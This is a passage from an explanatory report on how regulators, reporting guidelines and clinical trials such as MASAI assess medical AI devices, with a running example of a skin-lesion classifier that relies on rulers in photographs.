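On 18 August 2026, the FDA (2026) also issued a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. It covers software that produces open-ended output. Mondaq gives the example of tools that draft a preliminary report on a chest X-ray for a radiologist to review. The lesion classifier is a much simpler case because it chooses between two fixed answers.

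One idea in the discussion paper is to assess generative AI devices somewhat as doctors are assessed. A developer would first test the software's clinical knowledge, safety and communication, then confirm that it performs as intended in real or realistic conditions. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and doesn't commit the device centre to any approach. The deadline for comments was 19 October 2026, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026).

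### Two laws in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 is binding law, and its Article 61 requires a clinical evaluation. In this evaluation, the manufacturer assesses clinical data to show that the device is safe, performs as intended and benefits patients. The manufacturer must also specify and justify the level of clinical evidence needed. The studies described above, of the lesion classifier's accuracy and of clinicians' performance, would be natural parts of this evaluation, although European reviewers would want evidence relevant to European patients and practice.

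Software that provides information for diagnosis generally falls into class IIa or higher, so an independent organisation, called a notified body, must assess it before sale. The class rises with the harm a wrong decision could cause, so software that might miss a melanoma would probably be in a class above IIa. The Regulation requires manufacturers to verify and validate their software, but it doesn't require an explanation for each result or set a test for saliency maps.

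The AI Act of 2024 adds a second set of duties. It classes an AI medical device as high-risk if the device needs assessment by a notified body. The duties for such devices are not yet in application. Four articles of the Act, as adopted in 2024, bear on explanations:

| Article | What it requires | What it doesn't require |
|---|---|---|
| 13, transparency | Organisations that use the system can interpret its output and use it appropriately, with instructions covering its accuracy and limitations | A particular kind of explanation, or an explanation for every output |
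| 14, human oversight | People can understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, resist over-reliance and override it | A saliency map, since interpretation tools appear only as an example of what may help |
| 15, accuracy and robustness | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, with accuracy figures in the instructions | A measure of an explanation's faithfulness |
| 86, right to explanation | People affected by certain significant decisions can obtain a clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Disclosure of the network's internal computation |

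Article 13 comes closest to requiring the developer to explain the classifier. The instructions must cover the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable". A developer could argue that error rates, a well-tested confidence score and clear instructions are enough for a dermatologist to interpret the result. Supplying an unfaithful heat map could count against compliance, because it would make the output harder to interpret correctly.

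Article 86 probably wouldn't help the woman in the earlier example, who wanted to contest her mole's malignant score. Its right to an explanation covers decisions based on most of the systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which include software for emergency patient triage. The lesion classifier would instead be high-risk because it is a regulated medical device, so Article 86 wouldn't normally apply. Where the right does apply, the organisation that used the system must provide the explanation, not the company that built it.

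Guidance issued in 2025 by the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group and its AI Board treats the AI Act and the medical device rules as complementary. A manufacturer can go through a single conformity assessment under the medical device rules, using one technical file containing both the clinical evaluation and the AI Act's material on data, accuracy, transparency and human oversight. The guidance, unlike the laws it interprets, is not binding.

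### The United Kingdom and the international forum

In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which are binding but specify no test for explanations of AI output. The MHRA, the FDA and the Canadian regulator have also jointly published non-binding principles on machine learning and on transparency.

One principle shared by the FDA and the MHRA, which the FDA cites in its draft, is to focus on the performance of the "Human-AI team" instead of the model alone. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), where national regulators work to agree on common approaches, published its own principles of good machine learning practice in 2025. They cover similar ground, including representative data, independent test sets and monitoring. The forum can't make law, so its principles bind developers only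 if a national regulator writes them into its own rules.

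## What do clinical bodies ask for, and how much of that evidence exists?

Authorisation allows a hospital to use the lesion classifier, but it doesn't show that patients will benefit. Doctors and health services look for that evidence in a series of studies, each of which answers a question the earlier ones leave open:

| Step | Question it answers | Could it expose reliance on the ruler? |
|---|---|---|
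| Retrospective accuracy: run the classifier on stored photographs | How often is it right on past cases? | Only if the developer compares photographs with and without rulers |
| External validation: test it on data from sites that played no part in its development | Does it work elsewhere? | Yes, if the new sites use rulers differently |
| Reader study: clinicians interpret the same cases with and without it | Does it improve their readings? | Perhaps, if the cases include harmless moles beside rulers |
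| Silent deployment: run it on current patients without showing staff the output | Does it work with this hospital's patients and cameras? | Yes, if this hospital uses rulers differently |
| Prospective trial: clinicians use it on new patients | Does it change what they find and do? | Only if the shortcut worsens the average result |
| Patient outcomes: follow those patients' health | Do they live longer or better? | Probably not, because so much else affects their health |
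| Monitoring in use: keep counting errors | Does it still work? | Yes, if the clinic's use of rulers changes |

Some of these steps can expose a shortcut that a deletion test missed, such as the ruler in the earlier example, where either the lesion or the ruler could produce a high score. A harmless mole scored 0.8 beside a ruler and 0.1 without one. If a clinic treats any score above 0.5 as malignant, the false alarm rate equals the share of harmless moles photographed with a ruler. The classifier would look good at a clinic where that share is 5 per cent, but it would call every harmless mole malignant at a clinic that photographs all lesions with a ruler.

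External validation at the second clinic would reveal the fault immediately, but not its cause. A prospective trial at the first clinic might miss the fault, because the shortcut works fairly well there.

External validation can also come too late. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, cite the Epic Sepsis Model, which uses hospital records to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Hospitals were already using the model when outside researchers found that it missed 67 per cent of patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18 per cent of all patients in hospital.

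### What researchers should report

Most of the well-known guidelines for medical AI tell researchers what to include when they publish a study. Four of them cover different kinds of study:

- CLAIM covers medical imaging studies in general. Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024), in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, published the current version.
- STARD-AI covers studies of diagnostic accuracy. Sounderajah, Guni and Liu (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, describe how more than 240 people took part in developing it.
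- DECIDE-AI covers the first, small studies in which clinicians use a system on real patients. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* lists its concerns as clinical utility, safety, human factors and preparation for larger trials.
- CONSORT-AI covers randomised trials. Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020), in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, added 14 items to an existing checklist for trials of any treatment.

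CLAIM has the most specific guidance on explanations. Under its checklist item, researchers who use an explanation method should describe it and report how they validated it in that study. A deletion test with a random map for comparison would be a good way to meet this item. But the item doesn't name a test, so researchers could instead report that two radiologists thought the maps looked right, which would only show that the maps were plausible.

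The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist has 40 numbered items, none of which mentions explanations. DECIDE-AI covers human factors, so researchers can report there how doctors used a heat map.

None of the 14 items in CONSORT-AI requires an explanation either. But its glossary lists a heat map as one possible output of an AI system, and researchers have to specify the output and explain how it contributed to decisions. The glossary defines these maps as showing the pixels that most influenced the prediction, which assumes that the maps are faithful.

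The guidelines cover testing with new data in more detail. Tejani and colleagues discourage the word "validation" as ambiguous and prefer "internal testing" for data held back from the training collection and "external testing" for data from elsewhere, such as another hospital. Researchers who do no external testing should acknowledge and justify this. Under STARD-AI, those who do should assess how the external data differ from the training data. For the lesion classifier, that assessment would be a good place to report how often each clinic uses rulers.

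CLAIM and CONSORT-AI also call for an analysis of errors. This may be the most useful item for finding shortcuts, because a reader who sees photos of harmless moles that the classifier called malignant might notice a ruler in most of them.

### Reporting a study and accepting a model

A paper can follow a reporting guideline perfectly and still show that the model is useless. Tejani and colleagues note that CLAIM was not meant as a scoring system, although some researchers use it as one. *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis* reviewed studies on dental X-rays and found an average CLAIM score of 73.3 per cent and a highest score of 82.5 per cent. None of the studies included external validation, and only one reported an explanation method. A high score therefore means that a paper is well documented, which isn't a reason for a hospital to use the model.

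In *FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues, 2025), 117 experts from 50 countries agreed on 30 recommended practices for building, testing, using and reporting on medical AI systems. Explainability is one of FUTURE-AI's six principles, alongside fairness, universality, traceability, usability and robustness. The experts rated each practice separately for research prototypes and for tools intended for patients, which should meet a higher standard.

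While drafting its guideline, the FUTURE-AI consortium discarded recommendations that drew a lot of criticism, particularly those that prescribed specific methods, so the guideline is unlikely to require a deletion score. Consortium members also disagreed about whether to recommend clinical evaluation at several centres or at the local one. Testing at several centres shows how much accuracy varies, while local testing shows whether a particular hospital can rely on the model.

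Health technology assessors have a more direct influence on whether a model is accepted, because they advise health services on what is worth paying for. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) does this. Its evidence standards for digital health technologies sort products by function and risk, and NICE expects stronger evidence for software that diagnoses disease than for software that books appointments. It also considers costs. If the lesion classifier found a few more melanomas but caused hundreds of unnecessary biopsies, an assessor would have to weigh one against the other, and a faithful heat map would help little with that.

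Professional societies mostly warn their members about where AI can fail. In *Inequity in imaging*, a subcommittee of the European Society of Radiology warns that results from a model trained on skewed data cannot reliably be extended to other populations. It adds that wrong AI output has led radiologists to make wrong decisions on mammograms and chest images. The warning is a good argument for local testing, but it doesn't set an error rate at which a department should reject a model.

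### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in Sweden is a rare example of strong evidence from the later steps. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* described it as the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results.

In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, according to Lund University's *AI support breast cancer screening fewer missed cancer cases*, software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women, in equal numbers, to this procedure or to standard double reading.

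In the early results that Kohli (2026) summarises in *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening*, radiologists in the AI group had 44 per cent less reading to do, and screening found 29 per cent more cancers. But finding more cancers doesn't by itself show that screening has improved, because the extra ones might be slow-growing while the dangerous ones still go unnoticed.

Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, therefore counted interval cancers. These are cancers that screening didn't detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) gives the rates, and the medical reference service epocrates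 gives most of the accuracy figures:

| | AI-supported screening | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | About 80% (calculated below) | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The figure of 80 per cent follows from the others. Each group had about 52,960 women, so the rates correspond to roughly 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 with double reading. Double reading missed 26.2 per cent of cancers, so the 93 missed cancers imply a total of about 355, of which screening found 262. Screening with AI found 29 per cent more, or about 338. Adding the 82 interval cancers gives a total of 420 in the AI group, of which screening found about 80 per cent.

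Kohli describes the result as a 12 per cent reduction in later diagnoses. This is too strong, because the difference is only about 11 cancers, and a rough 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers to 19 per cent more. MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that the new procedure was not worse than the old one by more than a margin set in advance. The interval-cancer result supports that conclusion, and the higher sensitivity is a separate finding.

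Screening with AI found about 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Some might have been found later, when they were harder to treat, and others might never have harmed the woman. Longer follow-up would help show how many belong to each group and whether fewer women die.

The MASAI trial provides this evidence without an explanation of how the network calculates its risk scores. Because the researchers assigned women at random, the two groups should have differed only in how radiologists read their mammograms. The trial therefore tested the software, the radiologists and the procedure together. If the network used a shortcut, the shortcut did not cause enough missed cancers for the new procedure to fail the trial.

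The result may not hold after the equipment changes. A clinic might buy a scanner whose images receive lower risk scores. The network might still rank the women correctly, but more mammograms would fall below the cut-off for a second reading, and the one radiologist who read them might miss some cancers. Chapagai and colleagues' classifier had a similar problem with oedema.

According to epocrates, the gain in sensitivity was consistent across age groups and breast densities. This is reassuring about the Swedish programme, but the gain could differ elsewhere, where programmes may screen women with different risks or use less experienced radiologists. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so double reading is also the wrong comparison.

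Explanations could help hospitals decide when to repeat the tests. If an audit showed that the network responded to image noise typical of one brand of scanner, a hospital would know to retest it before changing brands.

### How many authorised devices have such evidence?

Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for trials of all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025:

| Evidence found | Devices | Share |
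|---|---|---|
| Link to a registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted in the trial registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| Peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Trial with a patient-centred main outcome | 3 | 0.2% |

Patient-centred outcomes included death, serious illness, quality of life and the ability to carry out daily activities. In 28 of the 34 trials, the main outcome was instead diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure. Only nine trials reported results for any subgroup of patients, although subgroup analysis is one of the likelier ways to reveal a shortcut.

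The researchers searched the PubMed database for the names of devices and manufacturers together with words such as "mortality". They also used software to extract trial numbers from the FDA's online summaries of authorised devices, then searched PubMed for publications that mentioned those numbers.

This method could miss many trials. The summaries date from a device's authorisation, so they are unlikely to mention trials that began later. A university might test a device under a different name or register the trial outside the American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't read every summary and may have missed studies that were unregistered or that manufacturers kept private. Their statement that the other 1,323 devices have "no registered trials at all" is therefore too strong.

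MASAI would be a useful check on the search. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite one of its earlier papers, but don't make clear whether MASAI is among the 34 trials. Even if it is, they may not have counted interval cancers as a patient-centred outcome. They also describe all 34 trials as prospective but classify four as retrospective in a table, so their count of prospective trials is slightly too high.

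Another count suggests that the search missed some prospective studies. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covered 691 devices from 1995 to 2023 and found 53 (7.7 per cent) with at least some prospective data. This is about three times the share that Abulibdeh and colleagues linked to a registered trial, although prospective data need not come from a registered trial. It found reports of randomised trials for only six devices.

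The main conclusion would still hold even if the search had missed nine in ten trials with patient-centred outcomes, because the true number would then be 30 devices, or about 2 per cent.

### Does every device need an outcome trial?

ASCO AI in Oncology's *FDA-Cleared AI Faces an Evidence Gap* (2026) cautions that the findings don't show the other devices to be unsafe or ineffective. Many may also be low-risk aids for which an outcome trial would be disproportionate. For example, a program might outline a kidney on a scan and calculate its volume, while a radiologist checks and corrects the outline. Measuring the program's errors would be much more informative than testing whether patients live longer, and the developer would probably have updated the program before such a trial ended.

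Outcome trials also have to be large when the outcome is rare. Abulibdeh and colleagues propose that developers run trials with at least 2,000 patients after a device is authorised. At MASAI's rate for double reading, 2,000 women would have only three or four interval cancers, far too few to compare two procedures. MASAI needed more than 50 times as many women.

The review can't show how much of the gap this argument justifies, because Abulibdeh and colleagues didn't classify the devices by risk, autonomy or how closely doctors supervise them. They also didn't compare them with devices without AI, which may lack outcome trials too.

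The argument that lower-risk devices need less evidence is weak when even basic evidence is missing. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* found that 22.8 per cent of applications reported no clinical testing and relied on similarity to an older device. Even a low-risk measuring tool can be wrong, and testing it on stored X-rays is much cheaper than running a trial.

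The argument also doesn't apply to the lesion classifier, because a wrong answer could send someone with melanoma home. Its developer may not need a trial large enough to detect a difference in deaths. But a prospective study that follows patients until a biopsy or later visit establishes the diagnosis would be proportionate to that risk.
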